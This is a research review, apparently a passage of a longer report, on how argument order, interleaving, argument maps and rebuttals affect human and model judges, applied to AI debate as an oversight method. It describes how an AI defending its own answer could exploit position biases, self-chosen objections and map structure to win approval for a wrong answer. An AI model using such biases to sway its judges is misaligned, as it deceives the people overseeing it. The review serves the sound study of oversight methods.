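Jonas, Schulz-Hardt, Frey and Thelen (2001) tested whether showing information all at once or one item at a time affects what people choose to read after making a provisional decision. People preferred information that supported their decision, and the preference was stronger when the items came one at a time than when they chose from a complete list. The study measured what people selected, so the result applies to a judge who decides which objections to open, and less to one who reads them all.

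In *Effects of Scientific Evidence Presentation Formats Point to a Memory-Sampling Mechanism*, Schreiner, Rebholz and colleagues asked 930 US residents how likely they thought various psychological hypotheses were, before and after showing them invented study results for and against. People changed their beliefs more when all the results were on one page than when they were spread over several. Because the results were invented, nobody can say whether the larger change was the better one.

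When people judge which jar a set of marbles came from, the correct probability can be calculated. Suppose someone flips a coin to choose between jar A, with 70% orange and 30% blue marbles, and jar B, with the reverse. The person then draws twelve marbles, putting each one back before drawing the next, and gets eight orange and four blue. Each orange marble multiplies the odds on jar A by 7/3 and each blue one divides them by 7/3, so the odds end at (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, a probability of 97%. People usually give a more cautious estimate, closer to 50%. Sommer (2024) recalls a finding by the psychologist Ward Edwards that people were less cautious, and so closer to the correct answer, when they judged the marbles one at a time than when they saw the totals.

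Piecemeal presentation led to larger changes of belief with marbles and smaller ones with study results. Marbles are very simple evidence. Each has a known strength, none casts doubt on another, and a person who forgets the first few can carry on from the last estimate. An objection makes sense only together with its claim, so there is reason to trust the finding from study results slightly more for claims and rebuttals, although those study results did not answer each other either.

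### Who speaks first and who speaks last

Experiments on the order of two opposing cases go back at least to 1925, when the psychologist F. H. Lund proposed a "law of primacy in persuasion". Later experiments have found both primacy, where what comes first has more influence, and recency, where what comes last does. Janis and Feierabend (1957) found that a persuasive message changed opinions more when its supporting arguments came before the opposing ones. Walker, Thibaut and Andreoli (1972) had people judge a simulated trial and found an advantage for the side that presented second. Other mock-jury research, in which people play the part of jurors, has also found both effects. Among the studies that Qiao and Lagnado review, Tetlock (1983) found that people gave more weight to incriminating evidence when it came first, and Wells and colleagues (1985) found that an early defence case helped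 the defendant. Anderson (1959) and Furnham (1986) found recency. Costabile and Klein (2005) found more guilty verdicts when a critical piece of incriminating evidence came from the last witness rather than the first.

The results may disagree partly because experimenters ask for judgments at different points. Qiao and Lagnado gave 159 people four pieces of prosecution evidence and four of defence evidence, loosely based on the case of Sally Clark, a British solicitor wrongly convicted of killing her two baby sons. One group rated the probability of guilt after every piece. Their final rating averaged 67% when the prosecution came last and 48% when the defence did, and their verdicts shifted in the same direction. The other group answered only after each set of four, and the order did not significantly affect their ratings or verdicts.

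In a second study, 93 people judged the first set piece by piece and the second as a whole. Final ratings averaged 61% with the prosecution last and 55% with the defence last. The difference was again not significant, but the reported test implies a 95% confidence interval from about −4 to +15 points, so a fairly large recency effect remains possible. The first study had only about 40 people for each combination of order and timing, so its null result is no more conclusive.

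Qiao and Lagnado also asked people how likely each piece of evidence would be if the defendant were guilty and if she were innocent. They used each person's answers to calculate what that person should have concluded by Bayes' rule. People who judged piece by piece stayed close to the calculated figure at every step. Yet their conclusions depended on the order of the evidence, which should not happen if the strength of each piece stays fixed. The order probably changed how strong the evidence seemed, although small errors at each step could also have added up. People who judged whole sets of evidence departed from their own ratings when the defence came last, putting guilt at 50% when those ratings implied 63%. A judge who assesses each point sensibly can therefore still favour whichever side comes last, and waiting until the end to judge leads to other errors.

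Participants in these two studies all read the evidence in blocks, but the experiment with invented study results, which had 930 participants, also used an alternating order. The more strongly people believed a hypothesis beforehand, the more they changed their minds when the confirming results came after the disconfirming ones, compared with the reverse order or alternation. The researchers conclude that people remember individual results and combine them when asked for an opinion, rather than keeping a running total as in the belief-adjustment model. If so, interleaving should affect verdicts mainly by changing what people can remember when they decide.

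The last item in a series can have extra influence even when readers don't have to remember the earlier ones. In *Time for an Update*, Schreiner, Quevedo Pütter and Rebholz (2024) showed 297 people rows of four to twelve invented study results for each of 20 hypotheses, as ticks and crosses along an arrow. Each row fitted on one page and people could look for as long as they liked, yet the last result still had more influence than the others. The extra weight may have been sensible, because the arrow marked the order in which the studies had supposedly taken place, and a newer study can build on older ones. In the footbridge dispute, the last line is only the latest turn in an argument, but a judge may treat it like a newer study.

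### Keeping a case together

The strongest evidence against breaking up a case comes from Pennington and Hastie, the psychologists who proposed the story model. In an experiment they published in 1988, people judged a murder trial in which each side's evidence stayed the same but was presented either in the order of the events or in the order of the witnesses.

| Prosecution evidence | Defence evidence | Guilty verdicts |
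|---|---|---|
| Story order | Witness order | 78% |
| Story order | Story order | 59% |
| Witness order | Witness order | 63% |
| Witness order | Story order | 31% |

The outcome measured was the verdict, and the 47-point swing is far larger than any effect in the experiments on alternating texts. The experiment had no independent check on whether the defendant was guilty. But only one verdict can be correct on the same facts, so one of the two lopsided arrangements must have produced many more wrong verdicts than the other.

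When both sides had the same kind of order, the conviction rates were almost identical. The harm came from giving only one side a coherent story, which an interleaved layout can easily do. In the footbridge dispute, it keeps the AI's three claims in their original order and splits up the critic's objections to follow them. The critic might have preferred to tell a single story about a town that never looks under its bridges, never paints them and would now have to close one for four months. A block layout keeps both cases intact, as does a two-column page if the judge reads one column at a time.

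These results and those of the alternation studies can both be right. A coherent case is persuasive, and readers who see the two cases in alternation remember them more evenly. Whether judges should be more persuaded or more even-handed depends on which side is right. To settle the matter, an experiment would need true and false answers of equal fluency, in both layouts, with a verdict at the end, and none of the experiments above had that design.

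### Where to put the refutation

Advocates also have to decide whether to mention opposing points and where to answer them. Wolfe and colleagues cite a 1991 meta-analysis by Mike Allen in which messages that raised and refuted opposing arguments were more persuasive than one-sided messages. They also cite a 2009 experiment in which readers rated short arguments higher when the writer included a counterargument and a rebuttal. In *Playing with Fire* (2008), a review of such research for lawyers, Kathryn Stanchi advises them to volunteer damaging information, rebut it early, and confront it directly and in depth.

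This advice helps advocates win whether they are right or wrong. An AI system that lists objections to its own answer and replies to each one immediately would be following it closely. The judge would see something that resembles an interleaved debate, although one side had chosen both the objections and the replies. The judge might then accept a wrong answer that they would not have accepted from a plain statement of the case.

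Research on false news can measure accuracy because the headlines are either true or false. Brashier, Pennycook, Berinsky and Rand (2021) showed 2,683 people both kinds. Different groups saw a "true" or "false" label before, with or after each headline. A week later, the people who had seen the label after the headline were best at telling true headlines from false ones. The order seems to matter less for longer corrections. Swire-Thompson and colleagues (2021) found only small differences in effectiveness between corrections that began with the myth and those that began with the fact.

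The headline experiment supports putting an objection after the claim rather than before it. It is weaker evidence about how far apart the two should be, since each label appeared with its own headline in all three conditions. The labels were also always correct, whereas a critic's objection may be wrong. A placement that gives a correct label a more lasting effect would presumably do the same for a mistaken objection.

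### Whether a claim recovers once its objection is answered

Under Dung's formal methods, a reply that defeats an objection fully restores the original claim, which researchers in argumentation call reinstatement. Rahwan and colleagues (2010) tested this effect on 20 people with sets of three short arguments. In one set, the first argument was that the battery of Alex's car was not working, so the car would halt. The objection was that the battery had just been changed that day, and the reply was that the garage had been closed, so nobody could have changed it. After each step, people rated their confidence in the first conclusion on a seven-point scale. Their confidence fell after the objection and rose after the reply, but it did not return to its original level.

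Bezou Vrakatseli, Prakken and Janssen, in *New Experiments on Reinstatement and Gradual Acceptability of Arguments*, repeated the test with more people and added two variations. They recruited 130 people for each version, of whom 96 to 110 finished. In the repeat of the original test, the average rating was 5.61 for the claim alone and 5.21 after the objection and the reply, a loss of about 0.4 standard deviations. The reply did not fully restore the claim's rating, which is also the result the QuAD rule gives.

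In one variation, people saw all three arguments at once and gave a single rating, which averaged 5.12. The researchers had expected a higher rating than with step-by-step presentation, because nobody would first commit to the claim and then be surprised. The rating was instead 0.09 lower, a difference that was not significant. Based on the reported averages and spreads, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.35 to +0.17, so a large benefit from showing everything together is unlikely. More people abandoned this version (26%) than either of the others, perhaps because they found it harder.

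In the other variation, people first read general rules, such as that a car will stop if its battery is not working. Reading the rules raised their confidence in the claim at both the start and the end, though confidence still did not return fully to its starting level. The higher starting confidence counts against the idea that the objection does harm by reminding people of weaknesses they had overlooked, because the rules would then have lowered it.

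There are other possible explanations. "The battery has been changed" and "the battery is not working" contradict each other, so some people may have thought the claim and the objection counted equally against each other. If so, even the formal methods do not fully restore the claim. The claim also came first in every version, including the one that showed everything at once, so the experiments cannot separate the effect of the objection from an effect of order.

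Incomplete recovery is not necessarily a mistake. The outcome measured was confidence in invented claims, which had no true answer to check against, and a reasonable person might doubt the reply. A closed garage does not prove that nobody changed the battery at home. In the footbridge dispute, a judge who reads that the deck was not inspected and then reads about the drone film may reasonably wonder how good the film was. That doubt is useful if the deck is rusty, but if the deck is sound, a critic could lower the judge's confidence in a correct answer by raising many objections that the AI can answer. This evidence suggests that seeing each reply next to its objection would not fully restore that confidence.

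## Experiments comparing argument maps with prose

An argument map draws the connections between statements as lines, so it should help judges avoid missing links and scoring a claim too high or too low as a result. In experiments, maps have fairly reliably helped people remember arguments, at least for a few minutes. They have not improved people's understanding of arguments, and they have improved ratings of arguments' strength in only some experiments.

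### Building and reading a map

*Some Benefits and Limitations of Modern Argument Map Representation* (Rathkopf, 2024) describes a method that many philosophy departments now teach. The mapmaker finds the conclusion, picks out the other claims and arranges them below it in an upside-down tree, with one claim in each box. Lines replace words such as "therefore" and "since". In Rathkopf's examples, green lines mark reasons and red lines mark objections.

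The mapmaker also has to decide whether the claims support the conclusion separately or only together, which prose often leaves open. The footbridge dispute allows both:

```
Three separate reasons        One reason with three premises

     "Repair it"                     "Repair it"
     |    |    |                          |
     C1   C2   C3                  [ C1 + C2 + C3 ]
     ^    ^    ^                     ^    ^    ^
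     O1   O2   O3                    O1   O2   O3
     ^    ^    ^                     ^    ^    ^
     R1   R2   R3                    R1   R2   R3
```

If the drone film does not exist and the deck is rusty, C1 fails. C2 and C3 still support repair in the left-hand map, but the whole case fails in the right-hand map, as it should. The sentences in the boxes are identical, so whoever draws the map can influence the verdict. An AI defending its own answer would do better with the left-hand version.

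Rathkopf's maps are strict trees, in which each box has only one route to the conclusion. O1, the objection about the uninspected deck, therefore cannot have a second arrow to C3, and the mapmaker has to copy it, as in an interleaved text.

Some objections dispute what follows from a claim rather than the claim itself. A critic who raises O2 can accept that repair costs a third as much as a new bridge but argue that the figure leaves something out. Rathkopf advises mapmakers to find the unstated premise behind such an argument and give it its own box. This also helps with R2, the reply that a new bridge would close the crossing for nine months. The four-month closure counts against repair only if a new bridge would close the crossing for less time. R2 contradicts that premise, and a judge who sees the premise in its own box is less likely to misread R2 as a denial of O2.

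A reader evaluates a map one step at a time, where a step is a conclusion and the premises directly beneath it. The reader checks whether the premises could all be true and the conclusion false, and whether the premises that have no support of their own are likely to be true. In the footbridge dispute, the film could be accurate and the underside still rusty if the drone missed part of the underside, and the council might also ask to see the film. If a step fails, the reader follows the lines upwards to see what else loses support. A step rarely contains more than five or six claims, so even with a large map the reader seldom has to think about more than that at once. Rathkopf argues for these advantages from the design of maps and ran no experiment.

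### Recall and comprehension

In *The evaluation of argument mapping as a learning tool*, Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart (2010) gave 400 undergraduates ten minutes to study an argument about whether computers can think. Each student received a colour map, a black-and-white map or a text, with either 30 or 50 statements. Students who studied a map, whether or not it had colour, remembered more than those who read the text, but they did not understand the argument any better.

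The same researchers ran three more experiments, which *An examination of the effects of argument mapping on students' memory* (Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart, 2013) reported in more detail. Two compared reading a map with reading a text. The first of these had 131 students. The second used an argument about whether aggression has biological causes and began with 286 students, of whom 199 came back a week later.

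| Test | Text | Map |
|---|---|---|
| **Recall** | | |
| Experiment 1, in a lecture hall (out of 28) | 5.80 | 7.97 |
| Experiment 1, alone in a booth (out of 28) | 4.29 | 6.18 |
| Experiment 2, 30 statements, at once (out of 24) | 7.76 | 10.83 |
| Experiment 2, 30 statements, a week later | 6.28 | 7.58 |
| Experiment 2, 50 statements, at once | 5.26 | 6.47 |
| Experiment 2, 50 statements, a week later | 3.94 | 4.05 |
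| **Comprehension** | | |
| Experiment 1, in a lecture hall (out of 12) | 7.08 | 6.58 |
| Experiment 1, alone in a booth (out of 12) | 7.44 | 6.54 |

Map readers recalled significantly more than prose readers immediately after studying, but a week later the difference was no longer significant. In the recall test, students saw a statement followed by "Because" or "But" and had to supply the missing reason or objection. Argument maps label their links with the same words, which may have given the map readers an advantage.

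The advantage of maps over prose was smaller with 50 statements (1.2 points) than with 30 (3.1 points), though not significantly so. The researchers had expected maps to help most with the longer argument, because it puts more strain on memory. The result does not support the prediction that layout matters more as a dispute gets longer.

The comprehension test is closer to what a judge needs. Students saw 12 of the statements and said whether each one supported or opposed the claim that computers can think. Guessing would get six right on average, and no group averaged more than 7.5. The reported averages and spreads, unadjusted for reasoning ability, give a 95% confidence interval of about −1.5 to +0.2 correct answers for the effect of the map. The map is therefore unlikely to help readers like these substantially.

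That failure is surprising, because a map shows directly what each statement supports or attacks, though only for neighbouring boxes. To see that R1 favours repair, a reader has to notice that it attacks something that attacks a reason for repair, and longer chains need more such reversals. Dwyer and colleagues also suggest that the students, who knew a test was coming, may have memorised the statements without trying to understand them, and that a single lecture may have been too little training in maps. The researchers collected the materials before testing, whereas a judge can usually keep the map in view.

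The third experiment tested whether a map has any benefit that well-organised text lacks. All 136 students read a text of 30 statements about the right to bear arms in the United States. One group then filled in 12 empty boxes in a map of the text, another filled in 12 empty lines in a hierarchical outline, and a third took notes on a blank page. Average recall was 9.42 out of 24 for the map, 7.76 for the outline and 4.84 for the notes. Both organised formats beat note-taking. The researchers found no significant difference between map and outline, but the raw gap of 1.66 points means there could still be a real difference.

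An outline that lists each objection beneath its claim is very close to an interleaved layout. Dwyer and colleagues concluded that the hierarchy may matter more than the drawing. If so, interleaved prose could provide much of a map's benefit for memory. But the comparison with note-taking was uneven, because students with a map or an outline received 18 statements already sorted into place, while the note-takers had to organise everything themselves.

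### Rating the strength of arguments

In *Graphical Representation Enhances Human Compliance with Principles for Graded Argumentation Semantics*, Vesic, Yun and Teovanovic (2022) tested whether a graph changes how people weigh arguments. They gave 98 master's students in Belgrade a short tutorial and then 16 tasks, each with two to four short arguments. Of these students, 41 saw only the text, and the other 57 also saw a graph with letters for the arguments and arrows for the attacks between them. Everyone rated each argument from 1 (very weak) to 4 (very strong).

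The researchers checked these ratings against four principles from formal argumentation, one of them in two versions. The figures are average rates of compliance.

| Principle | What it requires | Text | Text and graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Adding unconnected arguments does not change how the others rank | 73.1% | 88.8% |
| Anonymity between tasks | Disputes with the same pattern of attacks get the same ranking | 24.9% | 63.5% |
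| Anonymity within a task | Arguments in equivalent positions get the same rating | 71.5% | 91.4% |
| Void precedence | An argument that nobody attacks ranks above any that somebody does | 47.3% | 73.0% |
| Maximality | An argument that nobody attacks gets the top rating | 38.8% | 57.2% |

All five differences were significant. The result for independence is the most encouraging, because unrelated material should not affect how two arguments compare. In one pair of tasks, after the researchers added irrelevant arguments, 39% of students kept the same ranking with text alone and 82.5% did with the graph. A judge faces the same distraction when a long AI answer includes irrelevant material.

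Some of the benefit probably came from information that the text did not contain. In one task, two historians each conclude from a painter's letters that he had only one wife, though they disagree about her nationality, while a man called Roger says the painter had several wives. The researchers treated the historians' claims as attacking Roger's, but not the reverse, because they considered a historian more trustworthy. Someone with only the text could reasonably have thought that Roger's claim also counted against the historians' claims. The arrows showed the researchers' own reading, which was also the basis for scoring.

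People seem to need help finding the attacks. In control questions after the tutorial, only about 75% of the students correctly picked which of three graphs matched a text of three arguments. But the graph's arrows help a judge only if they are correct, and the two sides in a dispute over an AI's answer may disagree about where the arrows go.

A much larger experiment found no benefit from the graph. Petrović, Teovanović and colleagues (2024), in *Human Compliance with Normative Principles in Argumentation*, recruited 1,048 people online in Britain and the United States. Each person read one of two sets of three arguments, with or without a graph, and rated them from 1 to 5. In one set, the claim was that it would not rain today, the objection was that the clouds meant rain, and the reply was that clouds of that type do not produce rain. The other set was about whether natural water is healthier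 than water made in a laboratory, a topic the researchers chose to provoke a bias towards natural things.

The main test was for reinstatement, the principle that a reply to an objection restores the claim. Petrović and colleagues required the reply to score at least as high as the claim, and the claim to score higher than the objection. The QuAD scores for the footbridge fit this pattern, but only 10.3% to 16.5% of people in each group gave ratings that fit it. On average, people rated the claim about rain at 2.3, the objection at 3.2 and the reply at 4.1, so the objection still seemed stronger than the claim despite the reply.

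Earlier experiments on reinstatement found that a claim's rating mostly recovers after a reply to the objection. That is compatible with this result, because those experiments tracked the claim's own rating, while this one compared the claim with the objection. The wording also put the claim at a disadvantage, since "It's not going to rain today" comes with no reason, while the objection and the reply each give one. A judge might likewise keep preferring an objection to an AI's unsupported claim even after the AI has answered it.

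The graph also did not significantly affect void precedence, where compliance ranged from 44.4% to 69.8% across the groups. A programming error had left two of the four groups with only 116 and 133 people, so the experiment could have missed a gain of a few points, but it is unlikely to have missed one of 26 points, as in Belgrade. Petrović and colleagues suspect that people need a tutorial before they can understand a graph. Their participants had no tutorial and spent an average of 100 seconds on the whole questionnaire.

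Teovanović, Vesic and Yun followed this up in *Human compliance with computational argumentation principles* (2026), which reports two experiments. The first matches the Belgrade experiment in its principles and findings, so it may not be independent evidence. The second partly replicated the benefit of the graph, and a brief tutorial improved compliance with several principles. People given no ready-made graph also did better after graphical tasks, especially drawing the graph themselves.

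The graph did not help with two principles that the researchers added. One was sceptical precedence, roughly the principle that an argument acceptable on every consistent view of a dispute should outrank one that is not. The other was reinstatement, on which people again did badly. The researchers suspect that most people's idea of defending a claim differs from the formal one. This is a serious limitation for the oversight of AI, because a claim, an objection and a reply form exactly the pattern that reinstatement covers.

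Cramer and Guillaume (2019), in *Technical report of "Empirical Study on Human Evaluation of Complex Argumentation Frameworks"*, asked 61 undergraduates to search for treasure on an imaginary island. Each argument reported where an islander said the treasure was, and some islanders also called others untrustworthy. The students judged sets of three to eight arguments, marking each argument as accepted, rejected or undecided, first alone and then again after a small-group discussion. Their final answers were coherent 86.7% of the time, where coherence meant, for example, rejecting an argument after accepting another that attacked it.

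Everyone in that experiment had both the text and a graph, so we can't tell from it whether the graph helped. Faced with a complicated map, 22 of the 49 students whose answers were mostly coherent gave answers that fit a simple strategy of choosing "undecided" whenever there was any reason for doubt. Cramer and Guillaume attribute this to the difficulty of the task, since their earlier study with simpler arguments had not produced this pattern. A judge who must accept or reject an AI's answer can't choose "undecided" and may use some other shortcut.

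In *Text vs. graphs in argument analysis* (2021), twenty people analysed political debates using both a text editor and a graph editor. The researchers describe trade-offs between the two editors and report no overall winner.

### Formal principles and true verdicts

A judge can follow these principles closely and still give the wrong verdict. In the footbridge dispute, C1 and C2 each face one objection, and each objection faces one reply, so anonymity requires equal ratings for both claims. But a councillor who knows that the town has never owned or hired a drone should doubt R1 and rate C1 lower, even though this breaks the principle. Maximality has a similar flaw, since it requires the highest rating for a false claim that the critic failed to notice.

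People do bring this kind of knowledge to the arguments they judge. Cerutti, Tintarev and Oren, in *Formal Arguments, Preferences, and Natural Language Interfaces to Humans*, found that people's judgments of arguments in plain English matched the formal theory in most cases, with some significant departures. Polberg and Hunter, in *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation* (2017), also found that personal knowledge affected people's decisions. Cramer and Guillaume invented their island so that their students would know nothing about it. Such knowledge gets in the way of testing a theory of argument, but a judge of AI output may have little else with which to catch a false premise.

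One defence of the principles is that they describe only what follows from the attacks, and a judge can apply them after deciding how far to trust each statement. Vesic and colleagues propose testing graphs in which each argument starts with its own weight, such as the reader's trust in its source. If R1 started with a low weight, the councillor's lower rating for C1 would no longer be a mistake. In the experiments so far, though, a rise in compliance could mean that people followed the connections better, which would improve their verdicts, or that they paid less attention to the content, which could make their verdicts worse. To find out which happened, researchers would have to include some statements that participants could recognise as false.

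### Arguments that are hard to map

Rathkopf identifies four types of argument that fit badly into a map: reductio ad absurdum (showing that an assumption leads to a contradiction), charges of equivocation, refutation by analogy, and mathematical argument. Each involves statements about other statements, or about the meaning of words and symbols. The reader then has to look at several parts of the map together and loses the advantage of checking one step at a time.

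Equivocation, using one word in two senses, is probably the most relevant to a dispute with a persuasive AI. Rathkopf's example is the argument that evolution is a theory, that mere theories cannot explain anything, and that evolution therefore cannot explain the apparent design in nature. "Theory" means a causal account in the first premise and a speculative guess in the second. Each premise can look acceptable in its own box, so the reader has to compare the two to see the change in meaning. The mapmaker can add a premise that the word keeps its meaning and attach the objection to that, but the objection still has to refer to other boxes. Separate maps for each meaning show that one premise is false either way, but not that the argument relied on the change.

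A refutation by analogy presents a second argument with the same structure and an obviously unacceptable conclusion. The reader has to keep three maps in mind, one for each argument and one for the comparison. Rathkopf offers no remedy for the difficulty of mapping mathematics. A derivation introduces symbols and then uses them, so the order of reading matters, and he thinks ordinary linear text suits it better. An AI's answer that is mainly calculation would therefore gain little from a map.

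Rathkopf answers his own objections by saying that the difficulties mostly concern evaluating a finished map, and that people still learn a lot about an argument by trying to map it. Drawing the graph helped in the 2026 experiments, which is consistent with his reply. However, drawing a map would take a judge time, and a judge who has misunderstood the dispute will draw a map with the same misunderstanding.

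### Weak controls and an expert's answer key

Claims for mapping software once rested on very poor evidence. *A critical review of argument visualization tools* (van den Braak, van Oostendorp and colleagues, 2006) examined tests of four programs. Students who used Reason!Able for a semester improved on a 34-question test of critical thinking, but the study had no control group. The 33 law students who used Questmap scored 5.15 on a final exam, against 4.50 for the 40 who did not, but the difference was not significant and the students had chosen their own groups. Only ten people used Convince Me. Their beliefs agreed better with the arguments they had built, but the researchers did not report whether they had assigned people at random.

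Later work addresses part of this criticism. The experiments in Galway and Belgrade assigned students to formats at random, and Rathkopf cites three studies from 2011 to 2018 in which long training in mapping appeared to improve critical thinking more than other courses did. But those training studies measured a skill acquired through months of practice, so they provide little evidence on whether a single map will help a judge decide better.

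The experiment on the fourth program, Belvedere, was the only one in the review that van den Braak and colleagues considered internally valid. It also came closer than the others to measuring whether judgments were correct. Sixty students worked in pairs on an unsolved scientific question. They recorded the evidence for and against each hypothesis in a graph, in plain text or in a matrix, a table similar to the ones intelligence analysts use to compare hypotheses. Each pair then wrote an essay, and the researchers compared the links it drew between evidence and hypotheses with those of an expert who had done the same task.

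The students who used the matrix did best, followed by those who used the graph and then those who used text, but none of the differences was significant. With ten essays per format, a difference between two formats had to be at least about 1.25 standard deviations for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it, so the experiment could easily have missed a useful benefit. The expert's answers covered only which evidence was relevant to which hypothesis. Since the question was unsolved, nobody could check whether the students had settled on the right hypothesis.

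## AI debate experiments that change the turns or remove the rebuttals

Most experiments on AI debate use questions with known answers, so researchers can count correct verdicts. The experiments below change when each debater writes, swap the order in which the judge reads the debaters, or cut the rebuttals. None of them moves a fixed text from blocks into an interleaved layout, but each change bears on layout. If judges favour whoever speaks last, they will favour the AI on an interleaved page that ends every point with the AI's reply. The position of the rebuttals can hardly matter if judges reach the same verdicts without them.

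### Writing at the same time or in turn

In a simultaneous debate, both debaters' final speeches go unanswered, but in a sequential one only the second debater's does. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested whether this difference affects the judge's accuracy. The language model Gemini 1.5 Pro played both debaters, with a limit of 150 words per speech. The judges ranged from Gemma 7B, a small open model, to Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now several generations old. The study used 128 questions from each of nine tasks, covering reading comprehension, general knowledge, mathematics, logic, science and images. The judges' accuracy did not differ significantly between the two formats, and the researchers concluded that the second debater's extra chance to rebut was unimportant.

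A moderate effect on accuracy remains possible. Five of the nine tasks used text questions with no hidden source, and together they had 640 questions. If a judge is right about 70% of the time, the difference in accuracy between two independent sets of 640 verdicts has a margin of error of about five percentage points either way. Using the same questions in both sets would narrow this margin somewhat.

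A more serious problem is that average accuracy cannot reveal a bias towards the last speaker. Suppose a judge is otherwise right 70% of the time, but speaking last raises a debater's chance of winning by 15 percentage points. The judge is then right in 85% of the debates where the correct side speaks last and in 55% of those where it speaks first. Kenton's team compared average accuracy and placed the correct answer equally often in each position, so the average would be 70% with or without the bias.

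### A second-speaker advantage on questions without right answers

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, counted wins by position, which does reveal such a bias. They started with 300 subjective questions, such as whether a teacher should ignore cheating by a student who has had a hard time and needs to pass. They kept the 145 on which four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) each gave a stable opinion when the question was reworded. Every model debated every other. Each side gave three speeches of about 200 words, and Claude 3.5 Haiku judged.

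Each of the six pairings produced 290 sequential debates. If position made no difference, the second debater would win about 145 of them, and 163 or more wins would be significant at the 5% level. The second debater won significantly more than half in every pairing except o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash. o3 won 76% of the debates in that pairing, the most lopsided of the six, so few of them may have been close enough for the order to affect the result.

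The second debater had the advantage of writing each speech after reading its opponent's, and the advantage of having its speech come last on the page. A layout can change only the order on the page. To separate the two advantages, the researchers would have had to show the judge the same speeches in the opposite order, but a speech that answers another makes no sense before it. Instead, they switched which model spoke first, which produced a new debate.

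The second debater may also have had the better side more often. The opening model chose its position after reading a description of a judge whose views conflicted with the model's beliefs. The actual judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, did not play this role and was told to stay objective. Models often chose the position they did not believe, which left the other to the second debater, but they were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. Switching which model opens does not remove this problem, because if both models choose the same position, the second debater defends the other one in either order.

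The position being defended clearly mattered to this judge, which on average chose the same one in 86% of the 12 sequential debates on a question, whichever model defended it. Because there were no right answers to check against, nobody can say whether the second debater's extra wins made the verdicts better or worse. Even so, the result led Carro and colleagues to use simultaneous debates in their later study of people and models.

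### Judges that favour the side that closes

An earlier experiment left the debate text unchanged and tested whether models chose the closing side too often. Liu, Liu and He (2024), in *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation*, used written debates between people on debate.org, with the audience's vote as the standard. They selected 1,300 debates so that each side opened and closed equally often and the closing side had won exactly half the time. A judge that agreed with the audience, or made mistakes unrelated to order, would therefore choose the closing side in about half of the debates.

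When the two sides were labeled A and B, GPT-3.5 chose it in 64% of the debates and GPT-4 in 55%. With other labels, GPT-3.5 chose it in 63% to 67% and GPT-4 in 53% to 54%. The tendency was statistically significant for both models, though much weaker in GPT-4, the more capable one. Both models are now old, so the effect sizes may not carry over to current judges.

The selection of debates matters here, because closing speakers really did do better on the website. In a larger sample, a rule that always named the closing side as the winner agreed with the audience 68% of the time. Perhaps readers favour the last speech, or perhaps a debater who can answer everything usually argues better. Liu and colleagues' balanced sample removed this advantage from the audience's verdicts, and the models still favoured the side that closed. Their standard was persuasiveness, however, and an audience can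 vote for the wrong side. (The models also tended to choose the side that the final question named second, a position bias that is separate from who spoke last.)

Human judges can instead favor the side that speaks first. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), they were right 63% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, across 369 judgments. The gap was larger, at 75% against 32%, in the 72 judgments of debates that contained no deliberate attempt to exploit a bias in the judge. Giving the critic the last word to help it would have put it at a disadvantage with these judges.

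### Showing a debate in both orders

Khan and colleagues recommended that others also judge each debate twice with the debaters' places swapped, although this doubles the cost. Suppose a model judges 100 debates. In 50, it bases its verdict on the arguments and is right 40 times, and in the other 50 it picks whoever comes second.

| How the judge decides | Debates | Right when the correct side is first | Right when the correct side is second |
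|---|---|---|---|
| On the arguments, correctly | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| On the arguments, wrongly | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Picks the second debater | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| **Total** | **100** | **40** | **90** |

Averaging the verdicts from the two orders gives an accuracy of 65% and keeps either side from gaining by its place, but it does not improve the judge's decisions. The two verdicts contradict each other in 50 debates and agree on the wrong answer in 10 more. Assigning the places at random and judging each debate once would also give 65% on average, with half as many judgments.

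Kenton and colleagues found much the same in practice. Their judges often favoured one position, more so in debates than in other formats. Using both orders did not significantly change average accuracy and slightly reduced its variance, so they concluded that random placement was enough. However, they wrote new debates for the reverse order, whereas Khan's team kept the speeches and swapped only their presentation. According to Kenton's team, Khan's team always put the correct answer first when it used a single order. That choice alone would lower the measured accuracy of the judge in the table from 65% to 40%.

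Reading both orders, unlike random placement, also shows which individual verdicts may be unreliable. In the example, the judge is right in 80% of the debates where the two verdicts agree, so an overseer could accept those and send the contradictory ones to another judge. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) averages scores instead of counting verdicts. If the judge gives side A a 90% chance when A comes second and a 40% chance when A comes first, the average is 65% and A wins. The bias cancels exactly only if coming second helps both sides equally, and a judge who misunderstands the arguments will still get the answer wrong.

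Speeches can be swapped within a round of a simultaneous debate because they do not answer each other. In the footbridge dispute, the reply that a drone filmed the underside of the deck (R1) answers the objection that nobody looked there (O1), so R1 cannot come first. To give the critic the last word, someone would have to drop the AI's replies or write new answers to them, and either would change the content as well as the order.

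### Removing the rebuttals

Order and placement matter less if the judge would reach the same verdict without the rebuttals. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested whether the rebuttals change the verdict in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, using 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles. In the puzzles, which come from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, the solver must find the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. A proposer writes a solution, a critic agrees or disagrees with it, and they then exchange two rounds of simultaneous speeches. A weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. It sees the whole problem and solution, so it doesn't depend on the debaters for text it can't see.

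In the comparison version without rebuttals, the judge reads only the solution and the critic's opening assessment. The critic may agree with the proposer, so the proposer-critic format is closer to a second opinion than to AI debate as first proposed. In consultancy, the proposer defends its own solution without a critic.

The researchers measured performance with macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions:

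```
F1 for correct solutions   = 2A / (2A + B + C)
F1 for incorrect solutions = 2D / (2D + B + C)
macro-F1                   = the average of the two

A = correct solutions accepted     B = incorrect solutions accepted
C = correct solutions rejected     D = incorrect solutions rejected
```

If 75 of 100 solutions are correct and the judge accepts everything, accuracy is 75%. The F1 score is 0.86 for correct solutions and 0 for incorrect ones, so their average, macro-F1, is only 0.43, which exposes the judge's failure to reject anything. But macro-F1 can also rise merely because a judge divides verdicts more evenly between acceptance and rejection, so it helps to look at error rates as well.

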